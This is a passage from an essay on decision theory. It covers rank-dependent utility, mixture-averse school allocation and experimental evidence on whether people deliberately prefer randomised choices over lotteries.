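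By the same reasoning, someone whose r is *convex*, meaning that it gets steeper as p rises, can't prefer a mixture to both of its components. When r is convex, its value at an average of probabilities is at most the average of its values at those probabilities. Each term in a mixture's value is therefore at most the average of the corresponding terms for its components, so the mixture's total value is at most the average of theirs. With r(p) = p², A1 is worth -0.28 and A2 is worth -1.88, while a fair toss between them is worth -1.76, which is below their average of -1.08. A convex r gives every chance of improvement less than its full weight, which is how the theory represents aversion to risk.

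Zollman concludes that in Buchak's theory, someone who enjoys risk might mix but someone averse to it would not. This needs a small qualification, because he takes r(p) < p as the mark of risk aversion. An agent whose r stays below p but flattens out over some stretch can still prefer some mixtures, though such an agent doesn't dislike every risk. Chew and colleagues point out that in rank-dependent theories, nobody who dislikes every increase in spread that leaves the average unchanged can also strictly like mixtures, a restriction they wanted to remove. Economists often assume that people overweight small chances and underweight large ones, and *Deliberately Stochastic* lists this pattern among those that lead people to prefer some mixtures.

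Theories that allow a preference for mixtures thus explain it in opposite ways. Under cautious expected utility and worst-case rules for unknown probabilities, people mix to protect themselves, whereas Buchak's agent mixes because she is drawn to long shots. She can also regret mixing, because if the coin picks A1, she holds an option worth 1.38 and wishes she had chosen A2. The repeated-toss argument applies to her too.

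### Theories on which mixing hurts

A convex r often makes a mixture worse than both of its components. In *Allocation Mechanisms with Mixture-Averse Preferences*, Dillenberger and Segal (2024) consider a city that has to divide 10,000 children among ten schools with 1,000 places each. If the parents strictly dislike mixtures of equally good lotteries, the city can always improve on giving every child an equal chance at every school by choosing a different set of lotteries that makes some parents better off and none worse off.

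A smaller case shows how. Suppose three children are to fill one place at each of three schools, and all their parents value the schools at 1, ¼ and 0 and use r(p) = p². An equal lottery over the schools is worth

¼(⅔)² + ¾(⅓)² = 0.194

to each of them. Now suppose that one child gets the middle school for certain, and the other two toss a coin for the best and the worst. The guaranteed place is worth 0.25 and the coin toss is worth (½)² = 0.25, so every parent is better off. Expected-utility maximisers would disagree. They would value the equal lottery at 0.417, so the parent with the guaranteed place would lose by the change.

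Dillenberger and Segal prove that in any efficient arrangement, for any three schools, at most one child can have a chance at all three. If two parents with the same tastes both faced the same lottery over three schools, the city could shift the odds one way for one parent and the opposite way for the other. With three schools, it can choose a shift that makes the two new lotteries equally good. The old lottery was an even mixture of the new ones, so both parents prefer the change. With only two schools, any shift would help one parent at the other's expense. So at most 120 of the 10,000 children can face a lottery over three or more schools, and everyone else has either a guaranteed place or a lottery over two. The common method of lining families up in random order and letting each choose from the remaining places usually fails this test.

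Dillenberger and Segal list several theories that can produce such preferences, including rank-dependent utility, some versions of quadratic utility, and Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory in which people judge results against what they expected.

The procedure may look unfair, since children with identical claims must face different lotteries. The three families might therefore suggest drawing lots for the guaranteed place. If they accept reduction, the draw gives every child a ⅓ chance of each school again, and the value of everyone's prospects falls from 0.25 to 0.194. If they instead judge a two-stage lottery by how good each branch is, the draw does not lower that value, because all three positions are equally good.

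## Do people really prefer mixtures?

The parents in the school example dislike mixtures, a cautious agent likes some of them, and an expected-utility maximiser never needs one. Experiments can show which of these attitudes people have, but it isn't enough to see someone toss a coin. A traveller who is indifferent between Paris and London may toss one without violating any axiom. Experimenters have four main ways to rule this out:

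- They can charge for the toss, as in one of the sharing experiments.
- They can make one option better or worse in steps while the other stays the same, as Cettolin and Riedl did with their urns. She can be indifferent at one step at most.
- They can let her choose any mixture of two lotteries, and repeat this with pairs that lie on lines of different slope in Marschak's triangle. An expected-utility maximiser's indifference lines are parallel, so she can be indifferent along lines of only one slope.
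- They can offer her the mixture she chose against one of its components.

None of these rules out mistakes, since a careless person may pay for a coin she doesn't want.

Some experimenters have asked people to choose separately between a mixture and its components. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho reported in 1994 that violations of betweenness were widespread, and less systematic when people saw the mixture as a two-stage lottery. These violations count against theories that keep betweenness, such as weighted utility. But people who rank a mixture below both of its components also violate betweenness, so the violations don't by themselves show a preference for randomisation.

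### Changing an answer on purpose

People often answer the same question differently when asked it again. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee found in 1951 that people accepted a bet more and more often as its terms improved, instead of switching from always refusing to always accepting.

In 1985 Machina suggested that people might vary their answers because they want a mixture. Suppose the traveller's favourite lottery is a ⅔ chance of Paris and a ⅓ chance of London. A friend asks her three times where she wants to go and will book one of the three answers, picked at random. She can get her favourite lottery by saying "Paris" twice and "London" once, so her answers can vary even though her ranking of lotteries stays the same.

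Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this on 80 students in Los Angeles. The students chose between pairs of lotteries that paid tokens, worth five cents each, depending on the roll of a four-sided die. In three of the ten questions, one lottery was at least as good however the die landed. In three others, one was clearly better, though not on every roll. The other four were hard. In one, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two.

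Each question first came up several times, scattered among the others. Later the students answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing that they would. They were also offered a coin toss between the two lotteries once for each of the ten questions, at a cost of one token. The table shows how many students did each thing at least once:

| Type of question | Changed answer, scattered repeats | Changed answer, announced repeats | Paid for the coin |
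|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery at least as good on every roll | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| One lottery clearly better | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| Hard | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Any | 90% | 71% | 29% |

Announcing the repeats was important because it let students plan their answers, as they seem to have done. On hard questions, they took a median of seven seconds over the first answer and two over each repeat, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. A change of mood or a lapse of memory could explain different answers half an hour apart, but it is a poor explanation of different answers a few seconds apart. In a separate experiment with only one question and ten times the stakes, 13 of 26 students still varied their answers.

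The students also said they changed their answers deliberately. Two assistants classified the students' written explanations. They agreed on 52 of the students who had changed an announced answer, classifying 41 as having done so on purpose and only one out of indifference. One student wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". But varying the answers can't do this, because the experiment paid for only one randomly drawn choice. The chance of winning at least any given sum was therefore an average of the chances the two lotteries offered. The student may have been following a rule that works when every choice counts, as it does for someone buying shares.

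Changing an announced answer is free, so the 71% who did so may include people who were close to indifferent. The 29% who paid for a coin are better evidence of a strict preference for mixtures, though the fee was only five cents and everyone else turned the coin down all ten times.

Nadja Dwenger, Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker found similar behaviour in a laboratory and among people applying to university. Agranov and Ortoleva report in their overview of the field that 28% of the laboratory participants gave different answers when they made the same choice twice and a random draw decided which answer counted. When they could leave the choice to a free coin toss, 53% did. The university applicants used a German clearing house that asked them to submit several rankings of universities at once, only one of which would count. About 14% submitted rankings that contradicted each other,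 although they had no strategic reason to.

People are probably less careless about where they will study than about a few tokens. Still, some applicants may have misunderstood the procedure, and because the coin was free, choosing it doesn't rule out indifference. In a field experiment, the economist Steven Levitt offered people a coin toss for difficult decisions in their lives and found that they tended to follow it. This doesn't rule out indifference either, because someone who is evenly torn loses nothing by following the coin.

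### Choosing the odds

In *Revealing a preference for mixtures* (Feldman and Rehbeck, 2022), 144 students in San Diego used a slider to choose the probabilities for mixing two lotteries over prizes of $2, $10 and $30. They did this for 79 pairs, and neither lottery in a pair was better in every respect. A pie chart showed the resulting chance of each prize, so the students didn't have to work out a two-stage lottery.

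Mixtures made up 45% of all choices, and 136 students chose one at least once. Of these, 131 chose mixtures on lines of different slopes, which indifference can't explain if they maximise expected utility. Only one student's choices fitted expected-utility theory.

That last figure comes from a very strict test, which required all 79 choices to fit exactly. Only 14 students passed a much weaker test, which required just that some consistent ranking favouring better chances of larger prizes could produce their choices. The others contradicted themselves at least once. Still, 141 of the 144 were more consistent than 95% of simulated people who moved the slider at random. The slider therefore measured something about their preferences, but with a good deal of error, and some of the mixtures may be part of that error.

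Later in the session, the students faced two of the same pairs again, three times each, but could now move the slider only to one end or the other. Students who had given a lottery more weight when they could mix tended to choose it more often now, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.33 for the two pairs. Machina's suggestion predicts this pattern, although the correlations are modest and come from only two questions. They could also arise if students simply preferred one of the lotteries and so favoured it both times.

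Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*, asked how large the difference between two options can be before people stop mixing them. Each row of their list offered students a lottery with an even chance of $20 or nothing, and a sure sum that rose from row to row. For each row, the students chose a number from 0 to 10 that set their chance of getting the lottery instead of the sure sum. An expected-utility maximiser would choose the lottery with certainty when the sure sum was small and the sure sum with certainty when it was large, mixing in one row at most.

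Of the 148 students analysed, 72% mixed in more than one row. The range of sums over which these students mixed ran, on average, from $5.30 to $11.90, about half of the 19 rows. Nobody can be indifferent between the lottery and both of those sums. For 73% of these students, the range went above $10, the lottery's average payoff. Someone who always prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average would take a sure $11 rather than mix it with this lottery.

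These results are also a problem for cautious expected utility, which can explain why people mix two lotteries but not why they mix a lottery with a sure sum. The theory links mixing to the certainty effect too. Students who made Allais-type choices in the Los Angeles experiment did vary their answers somewhat more, but in this experiment students with a stronger certainty effect mixed less.

Agranov and Ortoleva doubt that carelessness explains the ranges, because the numbers usually fell smoothly from the top of the list to the bottom. But someone who used the scale to report her confidence would also write 9, then 7, then 5 as the sure sum increased. Sarah Arts, Qiyan Ong and Jianying Qiu found that the probabilities people choose follow how confident they say they are. Wording also matters, since people used a button marked "I am not sure what to choose" less than 10% of the time when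 Yudistira Permana offered it, although it also produced a random draw.

### Twenty bets at once

Psychologists have known since the 1930s that people mix even when mixing only lowers their chances. Suppose a cage holds 20 numbered balls. You can bet that the next ball will be between 1 and 15 or that it will be between 16 and 20, and a correct bet pays $25 while a wrong one pays $5. You should always bet on the first 15 numbers, which gives you a 75% chance of the larger prize. But many people who make this bet 20 times choose the first 15 numbers about 15 times and the other five numbers the rest of the time. Their chance of winning any one bet is then

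0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625,

and their average payoff falls from $20 to $17.50. Psychologists call this *probability matching*.

In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had 84 students in Ohio make such bets, with all 20 on one screen and one drawn for payment. The students also chose between a risky bet and a sure $15, and played two kinds of game, one against opponents whose past choices they knew and one against other people in the room. Someone counted as mixing if fewer than 18 of their 20 answers to a question were the same. By this measure, 64% mixed at least once when one bet was plainly better. 52% mixed in all four settings and 17% in none. A tendency to mix seems to be a fairly stable trait.

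They then ran further experiments to test several explanations:

- People might expect a low ball to be followed by a high one. So Agranov and colleagues told a new group that one ball would settle all 20 bets, which makes this belief irrelevant. The group mixed just as much.
- People might think the experimenters wanted variety. In an online version, a sentence in bold red told participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour by choosing the same bet every time. It made no difference.
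- People might treat the 20 bets as a collection. Another group made them one at a time, and learned after each whether it was the one that counted. The proportion who mixed when one bet was plainly better fell to 41%, and it stayed at 45% when the same people went back to 20 bets on one screen. Mixing between the risky bet and the sure $15 did not fall.

When the students in the last group made each choice only once, between 91% and 99% picked the better bet. Moment-to-moment variation in their tastes or judgements therefore seems unlikely to explain why they mixed, since it should affect a single choice as well. A preference for some particular lottery seems equally unlikely to explain it. By mixing, a student could get any chance of the larger prize from 20% to 80% in one question and from 25% to 75% in another, so someone whose favourite chance was 60% could have it both times. But in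 82% of the comparisons where Agranov and colleagues could check this, students chose different chances.

No fixed ranking of final probabilities fits such choices. Agranov and colleagues find that a theory fits better if it drops reduction and lets people value randomising for its own sake, at least for the choices between the risky bet and the sure $15. But they admit that such a theory explains mixing only as a taste for mixing. In the experiment with separate bets, some of the people who had mixed when one bet was better stopped once they had looked at the bets individually, which suggests that their mixing was a mistake.

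### Preference, noise or not knowing

Economists have three interpretations of why someone chooses differently when offered the same options repeatedly. Suppose the traveller, choosing between Paris and London, says "Paris" seven times out of ten. Machina's interpretation is that the lottery she likes best gives her a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of London.

On a second reading, she prefers Paris, but her judgement is noisy. Each time she compares the cities, passing moods or errors raise or lower the value she puts on each, and three times in ten London comes out ahead. This should happen more often when the two values are close. In some versions, it also depends on how hard the options are to compare. That would explain why Agranov and Ortoleva's students almost never changed their answer when one lottery paid 17 tokens on every face and the other paid 17 on two faces and 18 on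 the rest. The second lottery was obviously better, even though its average payoff was only half a token higher.

On a third reading, she doesn't know which city she prefers. If some of her values favour Paris and others London, and she can't weigh them against each other, a theory of incomplete preferences doesn't predict what she will choose. Saying "Paris" seven times would be as permissible as saying it ten times. Cettolin and Riedl's experiment with urns supported this reading for about half of the people who repeatedly left the choice to a coin.

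Most experiments so far can't distinguish between these readings, because mixed answers are consistent with each of them. A more direct test is to offer people their own mixture and see what they do.

### Offering people their own mixture

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, ran this test online with 900 people and kept the data from 676. Most of those excluded had failed a comprehension question. In the first part, participants used a slider to mix two lotteries in steps of 10%. In the second, they saw one of those lotteries next to the mixture they had made, and could mix these two as well.

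Suppose someone's first mixture, M, gives lottery A a probability of 70% and lottery B a probability of 30%. If M is her favourite of all the mixtures of A and B, she should put the slider all the way over to M when she chooses between M and A. Any other position gives her a mixture that she could have had in the first part and passed over. If she puts 70% on A and 30% on M, for instance, her overall chance of A is

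0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91.

On the noisy reading, by contrast, the 70% she gave to A in the first part is a sign that she prefers A to B. If a mixture's value lies between those of its components, she also prefers A to M, so we would expect her to put more than half the weight on A again.

Adeney counted a choice as a strict preference if it put at least 90% on the earlier mixture. About half of the first-part answers put all the weight on one lottery, so Adeney could not use them. The table shows the results for the rest. One group used the slider throughout, and a second answered each question ten times instead. A third used the slider but learned before the second part that their own mixtures would reappear.

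| Reading | Slider | Ten answers | Slider, told in advance | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preference for the mixture | 14.8% | 11.4% | 23.7% | 18.2% |
| Noisy choice | 75.7% | 78.4% | 75.7% | 68–69% |
| Neither | 20.2% | 19.0% | 18.4% | 25–26% |

(The columns add up to more than 100% because some choices fit both readings. The last column assumes the first-part mixtures people actually made and random choices in the second part.)

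If every mixture had been the favourite of the person who made it, the top row would be 100%. In the first two groups, it is lower than it would be if people had moved the slider at random. Adeney concludes that most mixing comes from ordinary preferences with noise, and that elaborate theories of a taste for mixtures may be unnecessary.

The experiment gives strong evidence against the idea that people who make a mixture usually prefer it to everything else on offer. But its evidence for noise is weaker than the 75.7% figure suggests, because the test for noise is easy to pass. Adeney's figures imply that a 50–50 mixture counts as noisy choice whatever the person chooses next, because it favours neither lottery. These mixtures make up about 40% of the choices that fit the noisy reading. Without them, the same figures imply that about 65% of choices fit, compared with 55% by chance.

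The test for strict preference is also harder to pass than the test for noise. The first requires someone to move the slider to one end or within a step of it, while the second only requires her to stay on the correct side of the middle. A person who likes her mixture best but is a little careless with the slider would fail the first test and might pass the second.

People may also have failed to recognise the mixture they had made. The original lotteries had between two and five possible prizes, so a mixture could have as many as ten, and participants gave less weight to lotteries with more prizes. This would count against the mixture in the second part even for someone who had liked it in the first. The third group's choices suggest that recognition matters, since significantly more of them fitted a strict preference than chance would produce. But this group had also been told that the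 returning lottery was the one they preferred, and some may have stuck with it to be consistent.

The experiment provides less evidence about people who don't know what they prefer. Participants could skip a question, and the computer then picked a mixture at random without showing it to them. The first group skipped only 8.7% of the questions in the first part, and answered 76% of those when they came up again in the second part. Adeney treats skipping as a lower bound on uncertainty, since someone who can't decide between two lotteries may still not want a lottery she can't see.

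### How often people pay

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, also defend the noisy reading. Their first argument concerns the Los Angeles experiment, in which Agranov and Ortoleva found that differences in expected utility predicted little about who changed their answers after controlling for whether a question was hard. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the design could hardly have shown anything else, because the hard questions all had small differences in expected utility, the easy ones had large differences, and no question was in between. The labels "hard" and "easy" therefore already contained most of the information about those differences.

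The first experiment used 20 pairs of lotteries to estimate each person's utilities and 37 other pairs to see when people changed their answers. They changed their answers more often when the two lotteries had similar estimated utilities, and they were also more likely to use a free randomising device on those pairs. However, the probabilities they chose with the device did not match how often they chose each lottery in repeated questions. This is evidence against Machina's suggestion as an account of repeated choice, because someone who varies her answers to get a particular mixture should choose the same mixture when she can have it directly.

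In the second experiment, the experimenters halved every prize in some pairs, which made the two lotteries closer in value. Participants tossed a free coin to choose between the lotteries more often in those pairs. We would expect this if people toss a coin when they don't much mind which lottery they get. People who strictly prefer some mixtures needn't toss more often, because halving all the prizes may leave their ranking of the lotteries unchanged.

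In the third experiment, people had to pay to use the coin. They did so only 4.5% of the times they could, and 165 of 221 never did. The other 56, about 25%, paid at least once, which is close to Agranov and Ortoleva's 29%. The two teams disagree about how much this behaviour explains. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people want to randomise, but not that this is why people usually contradict themselves.

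Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, reach a different conclusion. They repeated the Los Angeles experiment with 49 students and recorded how the students moved the mouse. A path that curves towards one option before ending at the other is a common sign of conflict between the two, so they measured the area between each path and a straight line to the chosen lottery.

As before, most students changed their answers, 84% in scattered repeats and 65% in announced ones. In announced repeats, the paths curved most on the first answer and were much straighter on the next two, as if the students had planned all three answers at the start. In scattered repeats, the curves stayed about the same size. Twelve students changed their answers even when one lottery was plainly better, and their paths curved more when they did so, so these changes look like errors. Among the other 37,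 a changed answer showed no more sign of conflict than a repeated one. Adamo and Coricelli argue that noise would have produced more conflict and that these students were deliberately balancing their answers.

This inference depends on what a curved path means. Paths would also be straighter on the second and third answers if students recognised the question and no longer had to read it. In announced repeats, where planning should be clearest, the paths curved more when students changed their answer, which could be a sign of second thoughts. Students who changed their answers to a hard question in one kind of repeat were not significantly more likely to do so in the other, although Agranov and Ortoleva had found such a link. Adamo and Coricelli also compared two simple models. Expected utility with errors fitted slightly better than a model in which people toss a coin when they are nearly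 indifferent, but they consider the comparison inconclusive.

Together, the experiments suggest that a minority of people, perhaps a quarter, will sometimes pay a little for a coin toss. Many more will mix when it is free, often because they are unsure, nearly indifferent, or following a rule that doesn't fit the situation. Some people do strictly prefer the mixture to both components, but far fewer than choose to mix. This preference may also depend on whether the outcomes are gains or losses. Early results that Agranov and Ortoleva mention in their overview suggest that people who like randomising over gains dislike it over losses.

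### From behaviour to a norm

Whether people pay to have a coin choose for them doesn't settle what rationality requires. That preference could be common and still irrational, just as a common mistake in arithmetic is still a mistake, and it could be rational even if nobody had it. But behaviour is relevant to some of the arguments for expected-utility theory. Its defenders often say that people who violate independence change their minds once they understand what they are doing, and experiments can test that.

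The experiment with separate bets is a partial test. When one bet was plainly better, looking at the bets one at a time stopped some people from mixing, and most of the effect lasted. When the choice was between a risky bet and a sure sum, people went on mixing as before, so their mixing isn't simply a failure to consider each choice on its own. However, nobody showed these people the argument that their preference implies a lottery is better than itself, so we can't tell from the experiment whether that argument would change their minds.

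Experimenters also have to decide what counts as an outcome. They usually count only money, and then anyone who pays for a coin flip violates independence. But if a person pays because she doesn't want to be responsible for a bad result, the description of her outcomes should include that responsibility, as it included the traveller's regret, and she may be maximising expected utility after all. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker proposed an aversion to responsibility to explain their own results, but Agranov and Ortoleva report that only a small group of their participants gave reasons of this kind. Most of the others seemed not to know what they preferred. In *Ranges of Randomization*, however, a wish to let the computer decide was one of the two main reasons people gave.

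How we interpret varying answers also matters when we choose for other people. Suppose an employer books trips for a traveller who has said "Paris" seven times out of ten. If her answers are noisy, the employer should book Paris, as Adeney recommends for policy in general. If they express a preference for the mixture, the employer should draw lots with a 70% chance of Paris. If she doesn't know what she wants, there is little reason to think she prefers either policy, and it might be better to give her more time or tell her more about the two cities. Her answers are the same in all three cases, so the employer would have to ask her why she gave them.
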